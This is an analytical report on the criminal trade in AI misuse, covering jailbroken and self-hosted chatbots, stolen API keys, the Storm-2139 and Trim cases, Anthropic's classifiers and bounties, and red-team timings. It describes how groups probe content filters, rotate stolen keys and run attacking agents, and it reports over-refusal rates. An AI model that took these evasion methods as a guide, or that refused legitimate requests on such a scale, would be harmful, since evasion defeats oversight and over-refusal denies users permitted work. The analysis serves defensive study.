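Mixtral is different because it is an open-weight model. A seller can run it on a rented or private server, and Mistral has no account to close.

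### Trend Micro and Group-IB disagree

Security companies differ on how many sellers have taken that second route. Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed the market for Trend Micro at the end of 2025 in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. They found it settling around a few durable brands, nearly all of them selling jailbroken commercial models, and saw no genuinely home-grown models running on dedicated criminal infrastructure. Training a competitive model is enormously expensive, and a criminal can instead exploit one that somebody else has paid for.

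Group-IB reports at least three active vendors of self-hosted chatbots, which charge $30 to $200 a month. Group-IB confirmed that its main example, Nytheon AI, worked and had no ethical restrictions. The sellers claim that Nytheon is an 80-billion-parameter model that runs without any outside cloud service.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between making a model and hosting one. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, Cato Networks found that Nytheon used several legitimate open-source models. Nytheon could be self-hosted, as Group-IB says, without its operators having built the models. Some conflict remains, because Trend Micro also looked for dedicated criminal infrastructure. Group-IB's list of unrestricted, self-hosted chatbots also includes "Xantrox". If that is Xanthorox, as seems likely, Group-IB accepted a claim of self-hosting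 that Trend Micro and Google have since contradicted.

The number of customers is also uncertain. The white paper says that the vendors' customer base "likely" exceeds 1,000 users and doesn't explain the estimate. Group-IB's press release omits the "likely". If 1,000 people each paid $30 to $200 a month, the vendors would share $30,000 to $200,000 in monthly revenue. They would earn far less if most of them had registered without paying.

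A leak from another service suggests that this matters a great deal. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from December, covers research by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The researchers examined the leaked source code of a supposed hacking AI. It had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had paid. The service used an open Mistral model, which was instructed to act like an AI without restrictions and answered from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. The advertised tools for scanning networks and generating self-changing viruses did not exist. If only 5% of the 1,000 users Group-IB reported also paid, the vendors would have 50 paying customers between them.

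Fraud of this kind is common enough that Rapid7 calls some of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services. Rapid7 finds real demand and some useful products, but also many short-lived rebrands and public models sold at inflated prices. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers using AI as a marketing label. In April 2026, one advertised a connection to Claude as a new feature of Cobalt Strike, a long-established intrusion tool. Sophos had not validated the sellers' claims, and many forum members doubted them. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* had found the same scepticism when WormGPT and FraudGPT were new.

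*Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports Sophos' finding that some hackers expected to lose work to AI. They were worried about AI in general, though, and ordinary coding assistants could do that work without a criminal chatbot.

### Counting the trade

Group-IB has published two incompatible accounts of how fast the sale of jailbreaks is growing. Its online guide to jailbreak detection says analysts found 251 requests or listings in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. The white paper says the volume for those nine months "almost equaled" the 2024 total, and the press release makes the same claim.

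The white paper is more credible because it includes the quarterly counts, which appear to add up to about 108 posts in 2024 and 106 in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, 2025 would have ended about 30% higher than 2024. The white paper also includes the number 251, but as the count of jailbreak posts about OpenAI's models since January 2021, possibly with duplicates. The guide's 2025 total seems to be a misreading of that count. Some of the posts shared jailbreaks rather than selling them, so even the correct numbers don't measure sales.

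A similar problem affects Group-IB's best-known statistic, that new forum threads with AI keywords in their titles rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all the growth came with ChatGPT, and the yearly count has been flat since, at 24,084 in 2023, 26,134 in 2024 and 23,621 in 2025.

Hughes and colleagues provide a check from researchers who don't sell security products. They searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for AI-related terms and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed a sample of 3,203. The team later extended the collection to July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads.

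The researchers found that discussion of criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time. Much of the talk consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future, and the researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners using these chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. When the apparent developers of one well-known product shut it down, they wrote that anybody could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

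In 2026 the forums turned to Claude, mostly for ordinary programming. Scams grew as well, often involving fake resale of access to it.

This is the best available evidence on how much the trade matters, but it covers only forums that anyone can join. Many sellers now use Telegram, and a criminal who has found something useful may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally have produced a secondary market in tools and tutorials, as earlier ones did, and they found no such market. I think their argument is good for beginners but weaker for organised groups, which have no need to sell tutorials.

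### When another model will do

When one AI model refuses a request, a criminal can try another, whereas malware authors can't choose which antivirus products their victims use. A refusal therefore hinders the criminal only to the extent that the model that refused is better than the best one that will help.

Suppose a leading commercial model would save a fraudster ten hours a week, and an unrestricted open-weight model would save eight. The commercial model's guardrails then add two hours to the fraudster's work week. The fraudster would pay no more for jailbroken access than those two hours are worth, because the open-weight model saves the other eight for free.

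Unrestricted models are easy to find. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped how 17,104 models on the hosting site Hugging Face derived from one another and from training datasets. They used these relationships to identify 11,598 models without proper safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were unrestricted. On three underground forums, they also found experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT.

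Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, but downloads are a poor guide to criminal use. The most popular model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. It is a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation, and many other models build on it. Only 32 relevant listings appeared on the forums, and erotic role-play was among the main uses.

It is less clear how much a criminal loses by switching, though a phishing email has never required the best model. Sancho and colleagues wrote in their work on Xanthorox that locally run models still could not match those of the major providers. Hughes and colleagues reported that forum users told each other much the same. Jailbreaks for offline models keep working because nobody updates the model, but the models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers. In a more recent study, Positive Technologies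 rates open-weight models as comparable to closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. If that is right, the gap has narrowed a lot, at least for that kind of work.

Criminals keep looking for jailbreaks that fail within a week, and Kriminal routes its chats through Grok, which suggests that open-weight models are not yet as good or as convenient. Some of this demand is for convenience, since a subscriber needs no hardware or technical skill. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and trouble to hinder large-scale criminal use, even though determined people get around them.

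Some forum sellers charged about a dollar each for nonconsensual sexual images of real people, and the researchers also suggest that tracking the price of such services over time could show how well guardrails are working. The same idea could apply to chatbots, but the prices of WormGPT, Xanthorox and Kriminal cover offerings too different to form a series. A useful series would track the price of the same service, with the same underlying model, for a year or more.

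### No known Scan4You for prompts

A direct equivalent of Scan4You would test a customer's prompts against many companies' guardrails without the developers finding out. The market surveys by Rapid7, Ciancaglini and Sancho, Group-IB and Sophos describe no such service, and neither do Hughes and colleagues. Rapid7's list of what is on sale includes wrappers, Telegram bots, collections of prompts, open-weight models, stolen accounts and hijacked API keys, but not private testing.

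An invitation-only group could run a service like this without any of these researchers noticing. They would be more likely to notice a business on the scale of Scan4You, because it would need thousands of customers and have to advertise for them, as Scan4You did on hacking forums.

The product closest to Scan4You in these surveys is BRUTUS, which Group-IB found on a Russian-language forum. Its seller offers a subscription to reusable jailbreaks for several mainstream models. The seller presumably tests them against each model, but customers are buying the finished jailbreaks, whereas Scan4You customers supplied their own files and paid only to learn whether antivirus products detected them.

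Possibly nobody has built an equivalent for jailbreaks, and there are good reasons not to. A jailbreak usually has to work on only one model, and the attacker can tell from the model's answer whether it worked. Secret testing would also be much harder to sell, because any test against a commercial model's full guardrails goes through the developer's systems. At most, a seller could offer an account that can't be traced to the customer.

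## Storm-2139, Trim and the trade in AI accounts

People already sell untraceable access to AI models, often through somebody else's account. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider receives every prompt and can close the account that sent it. Attackers therefore try to hide their identities and keep a spare account ready.

Programs usually identify their account with an API key. On Azure, the Microsoft cloud service through which businesses can use OpenAI's models, the key is a random string of 52 letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Anyone who has the key can send requests, and the customer it belongs to pays for them. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves search for them with software.

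### Other people's keys

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team found that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but Microsoft says more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. They belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In the complaint, Microsoft says it did not know exactly how the thieves had obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published the same day, says the thieves had scraped exposed credentials from public sources.

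Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often with several levels of service and payment. Users made the images by typing requests into a simple program. The program sent the requests to a relay server, which passed them to Azure with a stolen key. Users therefore didn't need to know how to write code or steal a key.

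The program also told users when Azure's content filter had rejected a request, and the relay logged the filter's decisions. Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get around the filter. The group paid no Azure fees for these tests. Scan4You sold a similar verdict on each attempt, but Storm-2139's attempts left records with Microsoft. Azure normally stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Microsoft's investigators analysed the group's prompts and images, and the company says it has since blocked the methods they found.

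Some users may have wanted only free access to an AI service and not cared about its guardrails. The complaint covers seven users, identified only by alias or country. Microsoft accuses four of making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly used stolen access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Stronger guardrails would not reduce the demand for stolen keys from users who only want free access.

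### Microsoft goes to court

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, a date given by Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court allowed the company to seize a website the group depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025. Masada wrote for Microsoft in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help the company identify the people involved and learn how they made money.

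After the seizure, members of the group's online channels guessed at the identities of the unnamed defendants and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers then received emails, some apparently from members blaming one another. "They started giving up information on each other", an investigator says in Microsoft's later account. Much of the evidence from this seizure seems to have come from frightened members, whereas AVCheck's seizure gave police a customer database.

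One of the emails claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. The sender was accusing other people of a crime and had an obvious reason to exaggerate. If the number is right, the seven users in the complaint are about 0.2% of that relay's users.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The complaint contains accusations, not a court's findings. It makes claims under four federal laws and the law of Virginia:

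| Law | What Microsoft alleges |
| --- | --- |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants used Azure's computers without authorisation |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | They bypassed the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software and supplied tools for doing so |
| Lanham Act | They distributed harmful images whose hidden data carried Microsoft's trademark |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | They ran an enterprise that committed wire fraud and access device fraud |
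| Virginia law | They misused Microsoft's property and interfered with its customer contracts |

Microsoft's least obvious claim is the one under copyright law. It argues that its content filters are creative works, so the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted material covers the tools for accessing them. As an alternative to damages for its actual losses, the company asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing the controls, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It asks for the same range for supplying the tools. Collecting any of this from defendants in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult.

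Stolen keys make this kind of seller easier to sue than a scanner operator. Bondars could point to a scanner's lawful uses, whereas using a stolen key is unauthorised whatever the customer does with it. But a seller who opens an account honestly, pays the bills and adds a jailbreak hasn't stolen anything. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids renting out its services, so the seller would be breaking a contract, and Microsoft would have to rely more on its copyright argument.

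### Storm-2139 after the seizure

It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit achieved. Microsoft says in its complaint that use of the stolen keys would have continued beyond September 2024 if it had not invalidated and replaced them. It also says the defendants continued their scheme until at least January 2025 and would probably resume their attacks if they got more keys. Replacing the stolen keys evidently stopped their use but did not end the business.

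Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, says the domain seizures cut off the group's revenue, but not how large that revenue was or whether customers found another supplier. The entry mentions no judgment or arrest. The list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after two of Microsoft's other cases, so Microsoft would probably have included an arrest in this one, though it might have left out a civil judgment. Tech Edition (2025) reported in October 2025 that Microsoft had referred the case to the authorities.

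The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the lawsuit in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, on his blog Schneier on Security, but was "not sure this will matter in the end". The booter seizures support his doubt, since their effect on attacks soon wore off. The best counterargument is that Storm-2139's members were frightened enough to inform on each other. A reseller has to trust the people who supply the keys and run the relays, and that trust may take longer to rebuild than a website.

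### Trim's tutorial and the $4 key

Criminals who lack the skill to steal an API key can buy one. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, a report for Cato Networks, follows a Russian-speaking seller called Trim. Trim began by posting a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus to a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026. In the post, Trim said they were new to the forum and wanted to earn trust. They also told readers where to buy a Claude API key for $4.

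Trim returned on 21 June with an automated service that scans websites for security flaws and writes a report. The service used Claude Opus 4.8 for part of the work and another company's model for the rest. The first 50 testers got free access, and Trim was looking for partners to help make money from it.

The product appeared within 100 days of the tutorial, but the tutorial's exact date is uncertain. Maor gives 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a news report based on the same research, gives 31 March. Maor's date is probably right because it comes from the original account. However, Maor also writes that "nearly three months" passed before the product appeared, which fits 31 March (82 days) better than 13 March (100 days).

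It is less clear that Trim had a business. Maor describes the product as commercially deployed but reports no price or paying customers, only free places for testers and a search for partners. Trim may have been offering something free to find people who might pay later, as Esteves did with reFUD.me's free scans.

Publishing the jailbreaks was risky because Anthropic's staff read hacking forums. Trim may have thought a reputation, which other sellers can't easily copy, was worth more than keeping the jailbreaks secret, or may have expected to find new ones when these stopped working.

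### What $4 does to the price of a test

Cheap keys weaken one of the main advantages of hosting a model. If each test carries a 1% risk of a ban, the figure used earlier, an attacker who runs 500 tests needs six keys on average, including the first. Six keys cost $24 at Trim's advertised price, while Scan4You charged $75 for 500 single scans. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could therefore test a hosted model more cheaply than a malware author could test a file in secret.

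If an attacker has probability p of losing a key on each test, and a key costs K dollars, each test costs an average of p × K dollars.

| Chance that one test costs the attacker the key | Average keys lost in 500 tests | Cost of replacing them at $4 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | $2 |
| 1% | 5 | $20 |
| 3.75% | about 19 | $75 |
| 20% | 100 | $400 |

At $4 a key, replacing keys would cost the attacker as much as Scan4You's scans only if the provider cut off access after about one in every 27 tests. The percentages are illustrative, and so, to some extent, is the price, which comes from a single forum post that doesn't establish how much use a buyer got for $4. Some keys on sale may never have worked, since Hughes and colleagues found that fake resale of Claude access was a common scam.

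The value of the keys also depends on where they came from. Maor calls them black-market keys but doesn't say whether the reseller stole them or opened the accounts. A stolen key can be worth far more than $4 to its buyer, because the victim pays for the usage until somebody notices. An account with a few dollars of prepaid credit might run out after a modest number of requests.

The calculation also leaves out the jailbreak, which the attacker loses too if the provider patches it, as Microsoft says it did after Storm-2139. Finding a new jailbreak may cost far more than $4, so a provider that bans accounts without learning from them would lose most of the benefit of seeing the tests.

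### How much LLMjacking is there?

LLMjacking can now draw on keys collected in bulk by automated searches, as well as keys that individuals find by chance. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for passwords and keys. A second system collected stolen login tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. These credentials were for many kinds of service, and the criminal used them mainly to break into companies. But a thief who collects credentials on this scale can easily pick up AI keys too.

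Companies also connect staff and software to their paid AI accounts through programs called gateways, so one break-in may expose several accounts. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, written for Microsoft, Gund and Maniath (2026) examined attacks on exposed gateways, including credential theft.

Symantec measured some of this activity with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). Most were searches for usable models or exposed settings files, or attempts to use stolen keys.

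That shows that people are looking for free AI access on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many found it or how much of it they resold. Even 20,000 addresses would have sent only about six requests each on average, which looks more like automated searching than regular use. One attacker can also use many addresses. Measuring the resale market would require knowing how many working keys were sold, their prices and how long they lasted, and a honeypot doesn't record any of those.

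The decoy did catch someone trying to make serious use of a stranger's model. The operators of an AI agent sent it their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out, and Symantec got a copy. The agent was supposed to look for new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

Markovic explains that attackers use other people's models partly to stay anonymous and avoid bans. In this case, they avoided the model provider's monitoring but sent everything to a security company. Like the customers of private scanners, LLMjackers have to trust that their activity will stay secret, since they can't tell a careless company's server from a decoy. More decoys would increase that uncertainty, and they would work even against people who use only open-weight models on exposed servers, where no developer is monitoring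 them.

### Revoking keys and closing accounts

How quickly providers revoke stolen keys matters more than how many they revoke. Revoking a key takes little effort and works at once, but somebody has to know it was stolen. Anthropic describes an attacker who used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and looked for weaknesses in another company's identity service. A $4 key that lasted that long would cost about 19 cents a day. If providers revoked every stolen key within an hour of its first misuse, an attacker would need eight keys, or $32, for an eight-hour day.

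Microsoft had a similar experience with a group it accused of selling code-signing certificates, digital credentials that Windows relies on to trust a program. The company revoked more than 200 of them in October 2025, but the sellers carried on, according to the legal blog internetcases' summary of the court's opinion, *Computer Crime* (2026). The court gave this as a reason to let Microsoft seize the group's domain and preserve its servers.

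A stolen key also makes a ban harder to use, because the account belongs to an innocent customer. According to Microsoft's complaint, the company normally emails a customer after confirming abuse and gives them a chance to explain or fix it. It can suspend the account if the abuse is severe or continues. This process is fair to a customer whose key was stolen, but it can give the thief more time. Replacing the key cuts off the thief without closing the customer's account, so it is the better response if the provider can tell theft from ordinary misuse.

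Bans are simpler when attackers open the accounts themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group based in China that used Google's Gemini several days a week for research, fixing code and building tools. Some of its requests triggered the safety systems, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that broke Google's rules. Google also disabled the group's accounts and other assets, but doesn't say how long the group had been active by then. After a request is refused, an attacker can still use the same account for harmless-looking work until the provider closes it.

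Some misuse is hard to detect from the requests alone. Google also found malware that asked Gemini to write part of the malware's code while it was running. The company says this request probably wouldn't look malicious without the surrounding context. A provider would have to connect the request to the malware, which antivirus companies are better placed to find than AI developers are.

Bans achieve less when replacement accounts are easy to get. If new accounts are cheap, some of Anthropic's millions of bans will have removed the same people several times. Attacking the supply of accounts may work better. A Vietnamese operation called Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold accounts to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure in 2023 reduced fraudulent sign-ups by around 60%. That is a larger effect than the booter seizures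 had on attacks, although Microsoft doesn't say how long it lasted. The result may not carry over to paid AI access, because these were ordinary Microsoft accounts, which are free to open.

### Identity checks

An identity check makes each new account more expensive, but criminals can still afford to open them. The code-signing case is a useful comparison because Microsoft had reason to be careful about who could get a certificate. The sellers used shell companies and forged government IDs to get through its checks. According to internetcases, Microsoft alleges that two of them created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts, which would mean they could pass the checks repeatedly.

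The checks may still have kept out many people without forged documents. They may also have pushed others towards buying from the few sellers who could pass, which would make those sellers more important and worth pursuing. Storm-2139's providers similarly served people who couldn't find keys themselves.

Stolen keys let attackers bypass checks on customers. By the time Storm-2139 used Azure's OpenAI service, Microsoft had restricted it to customers who met certain criteria. The group got in with keys it stole from companies that had already met them. Microsoft advises customers to replace keys with logins that give each person or program only the access it needs. But keys were the default for most Azure services, and customers tend to keep default settings.

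### Vetted access, researchers and privacy

A developer can limit its most capable models to fewer, more closely checked customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

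The early evidence is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the cyber operations in it used Fable or Mythos. The only case involving models of that class was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. Even Trim's product ran on Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds. The attackers also did considerable damage with less capable Claude models, so they may not have needed better ones.

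Vetting is difficult because criminals can resemble researchers. Google found that a Chinese state group had posed as security researchers when asking Gemini to help plan attacks on American targets. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have been paid $2,000 and $5,000 by two companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws, while also breaking into those companies and extorting them. If that is true, even a record of legitimate bug reports is weak evidence of good intentions.

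This confusion hurts honest researchers. Someone testing a hospital's security may ask a model the same questions as someone planning to attack the hospital, and a cautious provider will refuse both or ask for proof. A large security company can supply contracts and references, but an independent researcher may have neither and could wait longer for access or have to use a weaker model. A determined criminal group, meanwhile, may have forged papers or somebody else's key.

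Monitoring reduces every customer's privacy. With a manager's approval, Microsoft employees can read stored Azure prompts that the monitoring system has flagged. For services hosted in the European Economic Area, those employees must be located there. Like the developers that offer zero data retention, Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data opt out, and then stores none of their prompts or answers. If a thief misused such a customer's key, investigators would have much less evidence than they had against Storm-2139, and the customer would find it harder to show that somebody else had sent the requests.

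## Anthropic's classifiers and paid attempts to break them

An attacker who gets into an account with a stolen key or a forged ID still has to get requests past the model's guardrails. Anthropic has published how its classifiers work and paid hundreds of people to try to break them, so there is more evidence about how long they withstand attacks than for most guardrails.

### From written rules to a filter

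The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what a classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry but blocks explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

A model that was not trained to refuse requests then writes requests of both kinds, along with answers to them. Other software translates and rephrases these examples and disguises some with known jailbreaks, which makes the classifiers less dependent on particular wording. Anthropic adds harmless conversations collected from contractors and trains two classifiers on the whole set. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as it is being written and keeps estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops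 there.

Anthropic can build a classifier from a description of the harm alone, whereas an antivirus vendor needs a sample of the attack to write a signature. Anthropic can cover a new subject by changing the rules and generating new examples. Attackers can still look for a disguise that resembles none of those examples.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic's main results from 2025 come from two versions of the system. The first was a prototype, which Anthropic tested through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

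The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports included answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none included answers to all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers.

The second version, which the bounty hunters had not attacked, was practical to use. It blocked more than 95% of a set of test jailbreaks about chemical weapons that differed from those in its training, while the model's trained refusals alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

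Anthropic also held a public challenge in February 2025. Participants broke the system after five days and an estimated 3,700 hours of combined effort. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. The best bounty hunter succeeded 60% of the time when an answer had to be as detailed as an unrestricted model's. At that rate, an attacker whose project needs ten such answers has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of getting them all, or about 0.6%. The chance of completing the project would be higher if partial answers were sometimes enough or if the attacker could find the missing steps elsewhere, so this calculation only roughly indicates how much protection an imperfect filter gives.

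### The 2026 successor

The older system's filters read each request and each answer on its own, so attackers could get past them by making either one look harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that these disguises also made the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. A less damaging disguise might still exist, so the team changed the classifiers.

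The new classifier reads the answer together with the request. This made it harder to fool, but it took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, the team put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's own internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so reading it takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

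In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
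| With a cheaper classifier in front | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version adds far less to computing costs than the older system did. It adds less than 1% if the older system added about as much as the one from 2025.

The gain in robustness is much less certain, because there were so few jailbreaks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. Even with no improvement, there would have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The comparison also assumes the attackers were equally good each time, although the team had changed the questions and rewards along the way.

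Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Bounty hunters also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the version with a first-stage classifier that needs less compute. Experts working outside the bounty found some after considerable effort, so bounty hunters aren't necessarily the strongest attackers.

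### What protects the newest models

Anthropic's classifiers now cover more than weapons. The system card for Fable 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through distillation, and work that would speed up frontier AI development (Anthropic, 2026). The consumer apps automatically pass flagged requests to a weaker model, but the API blocks them unless the customer has arranged an alternative. Anthropic prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner, and said it would work on precision afterwards.

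OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive subjects and a slower model checks the answers against a list of prohibited categories. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

These systems still have to trade missed threats against false alarms. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that a working biologist would notice.

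### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays for much the same skill as the underground trade in jailbreaks, but it also pays bounty hunters to let the developer see their attempts and results. Scan4You's customers, by contrast, paid to keep their tests secret from antivirus vendors.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers standing rewards for universal jailbreaks that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers. It also aims to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating. Anthropic has also used bounties to test classifiers before release, as it explains in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The top reward in that programme was $25,000, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Bug Bounty for AI Safety Defenses*.

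These rewards are hundreds of times higher than the prices on crime forums:

| What changes hands | Price | Who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New universal jailbreak, Anthropic's prototype bounty | Up to $15,000 | The developer |
| New universal jailbreak, Anthropic's later bounty | Up to $25,000 | The developer |
| Set of jailbreak instructions, listed by Group-IB | $30 | Anyone who pays |
| Month of Kriminal, jailbreak included | $12.99–99 | Anyone who pays |
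| Claude API key recommended by Trim | $4 | Anyone who pays |

The goods are very different, however. Anthropic pays once for a new attack on some of its strongest defences, while a forum seller offers copies of something that may work only on a weaker model and may stop working within days. To earn $15,000 from $30 sales, the seller would need 500 customers. Researchers found two WormGPT payment addresses, which had received 84 payments in about eight weeks. The bounty is probably the better deal for someone who has a universal jailbreak and wants money. It is less attractive to someone who wants to use the jailbreak, or who can't pass a bounty programme's checks on participants.

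The average reward was also much smaller than the maximum. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the prototype bounty, including nearly $3,000 to people for answering surveys about their hours. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work, or anywhere from about $12 to $28 given the uncertainty in the hours. Many participants must have earned less than the average.

Low expected earnings also make the evidence less reliable. If a prize looks impossible to win, good attackers leave, and the lack of reports makes the defence look stronger than it is. For Fable 5, Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan ran a public bounty on an older model with very similar safeguards. By 5 June 2026 it had received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 unsuccessful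 submissions, and Anthropic then began paying those testers by the hour to keep them interested. Hourly pay avoids the problem of attackers leaving, though it costs Anthropic money even when nobody finds anything.

Prizes also encourage people to game the scoring. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in the prototype bounty mostly exploited how the software graded answers. Many of those answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

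The Fable bounty was easier on the defence than a real attack would be. Participants could not use the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Trajectory Labs, a professional testing company, did better on the older model with Fable's safeguards. It adapted an earlier jailbreak in five days and used it to get the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It also spent about five days looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one.

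### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a red team that attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, states that the team had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Recording only whether a system had been broken would therefore not distinguish one developer from another.

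AISI compared the time needed to break two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

Developers also differ in how well their models resist attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead said that some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to break and others' took around five hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences.

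AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

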